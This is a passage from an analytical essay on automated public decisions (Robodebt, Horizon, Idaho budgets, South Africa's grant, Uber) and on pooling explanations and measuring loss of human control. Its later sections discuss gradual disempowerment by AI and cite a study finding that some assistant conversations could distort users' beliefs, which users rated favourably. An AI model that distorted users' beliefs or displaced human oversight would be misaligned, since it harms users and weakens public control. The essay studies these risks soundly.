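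The scheme ended after two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which sits in public. According to a ministerial brief of June 2019, quoted by the blog North Coast Voices, defeat in Masterton's case would mean considering new legislation or administrative arrangements. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaging, and conceded Amato's case. It ended the scheme in June 2020 and repaid A$746 million. Averaging had continued for 32 months after Carney's ruling, amid a national controversy, so publicity was not enough to stop it.

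The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier rulings, opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The tribunal was replaced in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or implications for policy. It can also compel agencies to attend hearings, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou would like to think that these rules would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, but he accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. The rules also work only on problems that claimants bring to the tribunal.

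### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. Many later testified that when they phoned for help, staff told them nobody else was having this problem. This claim about the whole system was false, but sub-postmasters couldn't check it because they could see only their own branch's accounts.

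An early case nearly exposed the problems with the Post Office's Horizon system. In 2003, in a dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, an expert instructed by both sides examined the helpdesk logs and attributed most of the faults to Horizon. The Post Office settled confidentially the next year. In 2007 it won in open court against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who had no lawyer and could not prove that Horizon had caused his losses. The Post Office could then cite the Castleton judgment, while the confidential settlement kept other sub-postmasters from hearing about the successful challenge in Cleveleys.

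In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and others recognised their own experiences in them. Eventually 555 people sued together. Their lawyers obtained the supplier's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019, 16 years after the expert's report, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

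### Disability budgets in Idaho

Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho to live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs, and software uses that record to calculate a yearly budget. In 2011 the state notified people of cuts to their budgets, which reached 42 per cent according to a lawsuit reported by Courthouse News.

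The notice came with a copy of the calculation, which was much like the list of contributions in Ms Lind's letter. One woman's budget started from $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation. These figures showed exactly what the software had done. But the US District Court for the District of Idaho had already rejected two versions of the notice because they didn't explain why a budget had fallen since the previous year, and in its 2016 decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* it rejected a third.

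Sixteen people brought the case on behalf of about 3,600. The court certified them as a class and in 2014 barred the cuts for everyone. This restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The inadequate letters enabled the plaintiffs to examine the system, because the court made the state improve its notices and hand over documents behind the calculations.

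Their findings could not have appeared in any one person's letter. The state had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. After further problems, it built the tool from only 733, about a fifth of the original number. One region was substantially underrepresented. Officials knew that they should recalibrate the tool every year but hadn't done so. They had also never checked how many people received too little, though they estimated that 10 to 15 per cent did. Staff had raised 62 per cent of the tool's budgets that they reviewed in a stage called reconsideration, which the state later abolished.

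The state defended the tool by showing that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court replied that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was adequate. The case shows a risk for aggregate transparency duties, since the state had system-wide statistics and chose one that made the tool look sound.

Ordinary appeals could not have fixed the tool. A hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back, but not change a budget. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody would pay an advocate to help them appeal. In March 2016 the court ordered the state to produce plans to improve the tool, test it regularly and find a suitable representative for everyone who appealed. It also gave preliminary approval to a settlement that would let participants and the public inspect the state's methods.

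These remedies covered the whole system, but they have been slow to take effect. A programme manager testified that the state had stopped testing the tool during the lawsuit on legal advice, so the litigation delayed checks that it showed were necessary. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, Idaho still has no fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

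### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. The government checks applicants against its databases and has banks check deposits into the applicants' accounts. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else.

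Someone refused for this reason could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence. A person who had borrowed money for a funeral could know which deposit had caused the refusal and still have no way to prove that it was a loan. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that, at the appeal hearing in August 2026, the claimants argued that a 33 per cent database error rate and the rejection of 99 per cent of appeals were signs of systemic failure. A 99 per cent rejection rate is weak evidence that the refusals were right when the appeal uses the same information as the original decision.

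In an earlier challenge, in June 2022, the charity Black Sash contested several of the rules, including a cut in the income limit to R350 a month. The government settled and raised the limit to R624, but the bank checks continued. In 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the wider system, with affidavits from 79 applicants.

They combined these accounts with evidence about the whole population. In the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) records that monthly applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69 per cent in both months because so many people had stopped applying, so a report that gave only the refusal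 rate would have missed the drop of more than 5 million grants.

The claimants also relied on a 2021 university study suggesting that the system wrongly refused 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. This estimate is less reliable than the counts because the researchers inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and from turnover in the labour market. The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needed safeguards against fraud, that bank checks were the most reliable evidence of income, and that a broader appeal process would correct mistakes. The judge agreed that safeguards were necessary but said they had to be fair. He ruled that "income" meant money people received regularly from work or investments, and that the government's wider definition excluded deserving people to save money.

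The High Court struck down the online-only applications, the bank checks and the database checks in January 2025. The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

### Uber's suspended drivers

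In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because software alone had suspended drivers, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, which passed them to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

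The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the conduct to 2018–2022 and states that Uber has stopped it. Uber has appealed, so the findings are not final. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its policies now include human review, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*.

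The fine comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 complainants, but none of it goes to them because the regulator set it to penalize a practice, not to compensate individuals. The drivers did not have to prove how Uber's software worked, because the regulator could investigate that itself. But the fine came four years after the latest conduct it covers, and a driver who lost an account in 2018 had waited eight years.

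### From one case to the system

| Case | Early result for challengers | What happened next | Where evidence about the system came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unpublished tribunal rulings from 2016 | Averaging continued until November 2019 | The rule itself, and later a Royal Commission |
| Horizon | Expert's report in 2003, then a confidential settlement | Prosecutions continued until 2015 | Error records disclosed to 555 claimants |
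| Idaho budgets | Court order protecting the first plaintiffs | Order covered everyone from 2014, and the court found the tool unreliable in 2016 | State records and officials' testimony |
| South African grant | Settlement in 2022 on the income limit | High Court ruled against the checks in 2025, with an appeal pending | Government counts and outside research |
| Uber | Complaints by 171 drivers | Fine in 2026, with an appeal pending | The regulator's investigation |

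Whether one case could expose a fault depended largely on the kind of fault. Carney could find the flaw in Robodebt from one file because the same rule applied to everyone. Horizon's bugs were intermittent, so Castleton needed error records from other branches. Idaho's tool had faults in its training data, which the plaintiffs discovered only by questioning the people who built it. A machine-learning system like the housing agency's is closer to Idaho's tool, so its claimants would probably need the agency's records too.

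Obtaining those records takes money and time that few individuals have. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned more than $400,000 in fees by 2016, which the court ordered the state to pay. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. Acting together also protected claimants, because an agency can settle one person's case by cancelling a debt or reopening an account without changing anything else. That is much harder when the plaintiffs represent 3,600 people.

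Publishing rulings would have helped most with Robodebt, because later claimants and tribunal members could have reused the reasoning in a single ruling. It would have helped less in Idaho, where the first judgments were public but concerned the wording of notices. The plaintiffs there needed an order against the tool itself, and disclosure would not have been enough if the court could only recalculate sixteen budgets.

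These five cases are a biased sample of failed systems, because they are famous only because somebody eventually exposed them. Agencies may have quietly corrected other systems after a few complaints, which would make individual rights look less effective here than they are. Other faulty systems may still be running undetected, which would have the opposite effect.

### When nobody is hurt

All five systems caused people to lose money or work, and some people went to prison because of Horizon. The victims knew something was wrong even when they didn't know why, as the A-level students did when they opened their results. A gradual loss of human control might not give anyone a similar reason to complain.

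Robodebt took money from claimants, and it also took decisions away from officials. Compliance officers had previously examined files and asked employers for evidence. The new scheme was meant to operate without these officers in most cases, and a whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. Officials would have lost just as much of their role if the software had calculated every debt correctly, but probably no one would have gone to the tribunal about that loss.

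When Idaho abolished reconsideration, it removed the human reviewers and stopped producing a figure that could warn of problems with the tool. Staff had been correcting 62 per cent of the budgets they looked at again, which gave anyone who saw that figure reason to distrust the tool. If the tool had been accurate when the reviews ended and had become less accurate later, officials would have had no routine checks and no record of how often checks changed a budget.

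The Uber fine comes closest to penalising the loss of human control itself. Article 22 of the GDPR can require human involvement even when a suspension is deserved, so the regulator did not have to show that the software had misjudged drivers. But the regulator learned of the practice from drivers who had lost their income. Drivers whom the software cleared of fraud without human review had no reason to contact the Ligue des droits de l'Homme.

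## Can many individual explanations be pooled into a picture of the system?

The 171 French drivers who complained about Uber needed a regulator to find out what its software was doing, but a group of British drivers learned a lot about it by pooling their data.

The possibility of pooling explanations is the best argument for relying on individual rights to make a whole system legible. Ms Lind's letter leaves out the housing agency's refusal rate, but suppose all 40,000 people who applied in a year shared their letters, whether they were granted or refused. Anyone could then count the refusals, sort them by month and by group, and see which reasons were becoming more common. If each letter also stated truthfully whether an official had looked at the claim, anyone could see how quickly the agency was handing its decisions to software. The agency would not have to agree to publish anything,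 because it must already answer each person who asks.

### What 258 Uber drivers found

Uber used to calculate UK fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, and Uber discloses only some of the factors behind them. Drivers cannot see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger. One driver who challenged a payment was told that accepting the job meant accepting the price, which explains that payment but not how the system sets pay.

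Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used a different right, the right to a copy of one's personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. A non-profit called Worker Info Exchange requested these copies on behalf of Uber drivers, and the researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. They wanted to count the time spent waiting for a job, which an employment tribunal had treated as working time but Uber does not pay for.

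| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| What Uber kept per hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but drivers' costs such as fuel have not been deducted. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

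Uber had told journalists that its share was stable on average, and the drivers' records show the same. But Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and it tended to keep a larger share of expensive ones. If it kept 40 per cent of a £50 fare and 10 per cent of a £10 fare, its average share would be 25 per cent, but it would have kept £21 of the £60, or 35 per cent. This is how Uber could earn 38 per cent more per hour without raising its average share.

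Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week. This kind of aggregate transparency would not have revealed the pattern. The drivers' pooled records did, because they could be grouped by fare size, which Uber had no reason to do in public. People who can analyse the individual records don't have to accept the statistic the company chooses. By contrast, Idaho's officials could defend their budget tool with an average until a court made them produce the data behind it.

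Pooling also showed drivers whether their own experience was typical. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. One of the 21 could have correctly concluded from her own payments that dynamic pricing had been good for her.

The study's evidence that pay became harder to predict is less convincing. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested them on later years, scoring them with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but a model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. They conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge had lost much of its value. However, a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, almost as high as one trained on 2023,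 so the old patterns had not simply disappeared.

The drivers were also volunteers, from a workforce of about 100,000. Uber answered their requests after dynamic pricing had begun, so drivers whose pay had fallen had the most reason to take part. The volunteers were similar to other drivers in sex and slightly younger, but this does not rule out such a bias. It could exaggerate the proportion of drivers who lost out, though the records directly show trips on which Uber kept half the fare. The researchers also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as an increase in the number of drivers.

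In February 2022 Uber changed the system that produced the files, and for a year the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it. This makes the comparison harder, because nobody can use these records to check whether Uber's share had already begun to vary in the year before dynamic pricing.

Even so, this is the strongest example of pooling so far. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, calls it the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK. But the drivers pooled data, not explanations. The company has less room to choose what to say in a record of fares and payments than in an account of its reasons, so the study supports the right of access more than the right to explanation. The study also took two years of work with an organisation that could negotiate with Uber, complain to regulators and look after sensitive files. Binns and colleagues warn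 other researchers not to take on such work lightly.

### Donated credit reports

An earlier, larger attempt at pooling began in Germany in 2018, when the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch started OpenSCHUFA. The project asked people to donate their reports from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, people used the project's website to send SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests for their data and then donated over 3,000 reports. Journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of them.

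AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* (2018) summarises the results. Some people had rather poor scores although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as a record of an unpaid debt. SCHUFA also used several versions of its scores at once. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent for the same person. A customer's score could therefore depend on whether her bank had updated to the newer version, which would have been hard for her to discover from a single score.

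The journalists emphasised that their data were "by no means representative". They could show that people with clean records sometimes got poor scores, but not how many Germans this affected. These scores also did not prove that SCHUFA was wrong about those people, which would require knowing whether they later paid their debts.

A larger sample of volunteers would not have solved the first problem. Suppose a proportion *p* of the public has an unexplained poor score, and that these people are *k* times as likely as others to donate. Their expected share of the donated reports is:

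*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5 per cent and *k* is 4, people with poor scores make up about 17 per cent of the sample, whether 2,000 people donate or 2 million. Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the true proportion doubled to 10 per cent, the share in the sample would rise to about 31 per cent. It would rise to about 30 per cent if SCHUFA changed nothing but a television programme made people with poor scores eight times as likely as others to donate, so the organisers of a pool could hardly distinguish the two cases.

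Volunteers also depend on what the company sends them. Columbia Journalism Review reported that SCHUFA's free reports contained less information after the GDPR, a law meant to strengthen individual rights, took effect in May 2018. The new reports left out the scores from different versions, which had let people compare the versions and had been vital to the journalists' analysis.

### A public database of reasons

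The EU's Digital Services Act provides a way to pool explanations without relying on volunteers. Article 17 requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed contents.

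The database opened on 25 September 2023 for the largest platforms, and other online platforms had to join in February 2024. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.8 billion statements by 20 January 2024. In a ten-day sample from November 2023, more than half came from Google Shopping, often because a seller had put promotional text over a product image. Anyone can download the statements, which are dated and follow one format, so the database avoids several of the problems that the drivers and the German journalists faced.

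Two of its fields bear directly on human control. One records whether software detected the content, and the other whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If platforms filled these in accurately for ten years, anyone could plot how much of the work people still did. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, tested the platforms' accuracy by comparing 353 million statements from eight social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports for partly overlapping periods.

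| | In the platform's own report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Removed 94 per cent of violating content automatically | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | Removed 45 per cent of content other than advertisements automatically | 95 per cent |
| X | Automated 74 per cent of actions on accounts and about 37 per cent on content | No automation at all |

Facebook's discrepancy may come from how it defines "partially automated". The company has people check the accuracy of its software in general, and it may count this as partial automation of each decision. Trujillo and colleagues disagree, because no person takes part when the software removes a particular post. The term could describe a moderator who studies every case or one who checks a few a month, so the field would not distinguish between them even if everyone filled it in honestly.

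X's statements are harder to defend. X reported that it had acted on every post the day it was published and had never used software to do so. It also submitted about 466,000 statements in 100 days, although its report listed more than 2 million actions in 54 days. Nearly all the statements concerned synthetic media, but nothing in the report indicated this. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its transparency.

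Much of the remaining content was vague. Platforms can use up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping used the same standard text in 99.5 per cent of its statements, and TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5 per cent. Facebook and Instagram together used two sentences. AliExpress was unusually specific, but mostly in Chinese. Of the 33 fields about content, only eight were always mandatory. None recorded the software version, and the format had no place to explain how to challenge a decision, although Article 17 requires this.

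Most of these early problems remained a year later. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms between March and October 2024. They found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used the optional fields. On average, platforms put 41 per cent of their decisions in the catch-all category "scope of platform service", compared with 43 per cent in the first 100 days. X still reported no delay and almost no automation. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which the restriction was dated earlier than the post's publication. These were only about 0.1 per cent of that day's total, but they could make up a much larger share of a filtered dataset.

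Tessa and colleagues studied whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European elections of June 2024. The platforms had described special measures in their risk reports, but the database showed no clear change. The measures may have been small or worked in ways that produced no statements, or the categories may have been too broad to show them. The researchers could not tell which, even with over a billion explanations.

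Only one of the eight sharpest peaks examined could be confidently linked to the elections. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn removed a large number of comments and labelled them with the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. The dates showed that users had posted them about 45 days earlier, in mid-July. LinkedIn was the one platform that had chosen a precise label, and a different label would have hidden the connection. Most of the other peaks came with too little detail to rule a connection in or out.

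Researchers disagree about how far these faults undermine the database. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, judge that it falls short of its regulatory objectives. *Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million statements, concludes that the database lets researchers and civil society take part in oversight despite its shortcomings. Both views seem right. The database exposed contradictions that no user could have found, but it offers little evidence of whether platforms moderate well. It contains only restrictions, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of posts a platform restricts or to see which posts the platform wrongly leaves up.

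The Commission is still working on the rules. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms' separate reports now follow a common template, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. This should make them easier to compare with the database. On 2 December 2026 the Commission discussed the reports and the database with the largest platforms, according to its notice *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

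### Averages that reveal drift

A pool of detailed explanations can reveal changes that a list of outcomes would miss. The housing agency's average forecast in any month divides into a baseline and contributions, just as the forecast in Ms Lind's letter does:

average forecast = baseline + the sum of each input's average contribution

If the agency keeps using March's average forecast of €1,520 as its baseline, the contributions average zero in March, and any later change shows up under one of the inputs.

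| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | €1,520 | €1,520 |
| Latest month's pay | €0 | +€25 |
| Second job | €0 | +€10 |
| Time in main job | €0 | −€5 |
| Average forecast | €1,520 | €1,550 |

Forecasts have risen by €30, mostly because of the latest month's pay. Either tenants are earning more or the program now gives that month's pay more weight. Comparing people with similar pay would help to tell which. If pay of €1,960 in the latest month typically added €110 to a forecast in March and €140 in October, the program has probably changed.

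In 2020 Scott Lundberg and colleagues developed the idea of pooling individual explanations in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. They used a model that predicted how long hospital operations would take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms in the data it received after training. The model's overall error barely changed, but a plot of the room label's contribution to the error over time shifted abruptly. Similar plots revealed an unnoticed temporary data fault and a slow change affecting one heart condition. Ferrara's test for unequal treatment, which predicts which group people belong to from their Shapley values, is a more recent use of pooled explanations.

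The hospital plots required the true length of each operation, and people who pool their letters usually lack this kind of information. People pooling letters also need the agency to keep its method the same. If it recalculated the baseline every month, the average contributions would always be zero and the whole €30 would be included in the baseline. Careful readers could still see that the baseline had risen, but not which input was responsible. An input that adds €45 for half the tenants and subtracts €45 for the rest also has an average contribution of zero, even though it affects everyone. Analysts therefore often average the size of the contributions and ignore the sign.

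Refused tenants have the most reason to share their letters, but their forecasts are a poor guide to the average because they are all above €1,600 by definition. If the program became harsher, the pool would contain more people, but their average forecast might hardly change.

### Checking explanations together

So far, we have assumed that the agency is honest. Claimants might hope to catch a dishonest agency by comparing their letters. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters the claimants would need.

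In their framework, an explanation has two parts, a region *R* of people similar to the claimant and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the real program *f* within that region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

error = Pr[*g*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), given that *x′* is in *R*]

A group of claimants, or an auditor acting for them, sees the decisions and explanations given to a random sample of people and wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some tolerable level. Testing one person's explanation requires other people in the region it covers. The difficulty therefore depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer people, any method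 of checking will fail at least a third of the time on some combination of program and explanations.

If each region covers one tenant in 1,000, the agency's 40,000 annual claims include about 40 people on whom each explanation can be tested. If each region covers one in a million, such a person would appear only once every 25 years on average. Regions can shrink quickly as a program uses more inputs. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, any explanation that draws a straight boundary between the two outcomes is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the population. That is about one person in 20,000 with 10 inputs, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

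Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users with no access to the model can never guarantee that the model's explanations are trustworthy. They recommend an outside auditor with more access. Their conclusion is convincing for systems that judge images, and probably for those that judge free text, as social media platforms do. It is too pessimistic for many government decisions. As they acknowledge, people can check some explanations of decisions based on simple tabular data, and Ms Lind's forecast depends on only five facts. The €1,600 limit in her letter applies to many tenants, so a single letter to another tenant could contradict it.

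Their result does not apply to Shapley values, which come without a region. This helps claimants little, because a list of contributions implies nothing definite about what would happen to anyone else, so another person's letter can rarely contradict it. Even explanations that pass the test could mislead people in other ways, for example by matching the program's decisions while omitting the most important reason.

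### What a useful pool needs

The three attempts had different strengths, and none had everything it needed.

| | Uber drivers | OpenSCHUFA | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cases | 258 volunteers | About 2,000 volunteers | All restrictions that platforms report |
| Format | One company's files, without trip numbers | One company's reports | A common format with many optional fields |
| Dates and versions | Dated trips, but one field changed its meaning | Several score versions, until SCHUFA left them out | Dates, but no software versions |
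| Check on honesty | Drivers and passengers confirmed some fares | Little beyond the reports themselves | Platforms' own reports, which often disagreed |

A representative sample matters most for estimating how often something happens. Drawing one at random requires a list of everyone the system has judged, which the agency has but claimants don't. Volunteers' records can still prove that a practice exists or reveal a fault that affects everybody, as one file did with Robodebt. They can also track the same people over time, which makes the 114 Uber drivers better evidence of change than two separate groups would have been.

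With a representative sample, people can estimate a program's refusal rate without understanding the program. Günther and colleagues proved that one explanation of a complex program reveals little about how it treats other people, but sampling avoids this problem. Detecting a small rise in the rate would still take thousands of decisions, so a tenants' association could not do it with a few hundred letters.

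A common format lets people combine their explanations without months of data cleaning. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) argues that if platforms gave workers uniform information, the workers would understand how companies manage them and could bargain together. But a common format can also leave explanations with little or no content, as with the standard texts in the EU database. The format therefore has to require the specific facts of each case as well as a category.

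Dates and version numbers are easy to add when a letter is written but hard to reconstruct later. Ms Lind's letter is dated but does not identify the version of the program used to refuse her. If every letter did, tenants could sort them by version and look for a sudden change on the day of an update. The agency would also have to keep each field's meaning the same or announce any change, because otherwise a new definition could look like a new policy.

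Honesty is the hardest requirement to enforce, especially about the part people play in decisions. Tenants could compare their letters and notice an inconsistent income limit, but however many they compared, they could not tell whether the officials who signed them had read the files. Users of X could not have known from its statements that software was making many of the decisions. Researchers noticed because the Digital Services Act also required X to publish totals for the whole platform, and those totals did not match the statements.

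## How could a loss of human control be measured?

Someone would have to test the housing agency's officials to find out whether they read the files they sign. But the result would matter only if people lose something when officials stop checking, and an agency loses very little by handing its arithmetic to a computer. So it helps to first describe what people could lose.

### Why governments have needed people

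*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served people partly because they needed people to run them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that treats them badly enough loses revenue and cooperation, and its own officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. This dependence is less visible than elections, but it may have influenced governments more. The paper's evidence includes states that expanded schooling and political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

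Having AI do most of this work would weaken the dependence, even if every system did exactly what it was asked. Suppose the housing agency's program forecasts income well, a second system answers the phones and a third flags suspicious claims. The minister would no longer need several hundred caseworkers, any of whom could have objected to an unlawful instruction or spoken to a journalist. Elections would continue, but politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might not understand the resulting laws well enough to object.

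The evidence from rentier states is suggestive but not decisive. Many governments pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need, presumably in part because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes also lose influence once a government no longer needs the voters' taxes and cooperation. No existing government has reached that point, so this claim is untested.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make the danger worse. People have resisted in the past. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States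 have very different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss of control.

This criticism is persuasive about jobs but less so about the supervision of software. The textile workers could see the machines that threatened them, while few people would notice if officials stopped reading files. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes depends on somebody finding out, which is one reason to measure human control, and to measure it separately in each country.

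### Adoption figures

Kulveit and colleagues propose several political indicators. One is the complexity of legislation, a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Others are the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The paper gives no formula or threshold for any of them and acknowledges that there is often no outside reference point. It also leaves open how to distinguish AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

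Without an answer to that question, figures on AI's role mostly record how much people use it. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may be able to do more, and many people would welcome this. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, checking whether people can predict what a system will do, and sending overseers examples they should flag.

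It also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, which is riskier. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If officials are similar, a staff survey might find them happiest with the software that replaces most of their judgement.

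Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, since people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS can still get where they want to go. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These three safeguards are a better guide to loss of control than how widely AI is adopted, because an auditor could check whether an agency has each one.

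*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could attain with no adviser − what the person can expect to attain with one

The index scores both terms by the person's original goals, so heavy use of a good adviser doesn't raise it and can even make it negative. The model leaves out advice that changes those goals. An agency that wanted a similar index would struggle to measure the first term, because after ten years with the software, the agency might have no record of what its staff could do without it.

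### Control at different scales

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without commanding each sheep. On this definition, if four conditions hold, people can control a benefits system without deciding every claim.

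| What control requires | At the housing agency |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | Parliament can raise the €1,600 limit, or tell the agency to minimise wrongful refusals |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Staff learn which refusals were wrong, decide what to do about them and are able to do it |
| Enough capacity for whatever comes up | Enough people can decide the claims that the program handles badly |
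| Parts with compatible goals | The office's speed targets do not defeat the purpose of the allowance |

The paper applies this account to individuals, to coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central authority to set its goals, so a loss of control at that scale would often build up through local, sensible delegations, much like Kahn's small decisions.

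One group can also gain control at another's expense. A government might use AI to achieve more of its aims while its citizens lose influence over those aims. We could therefore learn something from the housing agency's override rate about how much officials control, but very little about how much the public controls through them.

### Spain's 95 per cent

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported gender violence will suffer it again. The score determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest, they give her an alarm button.

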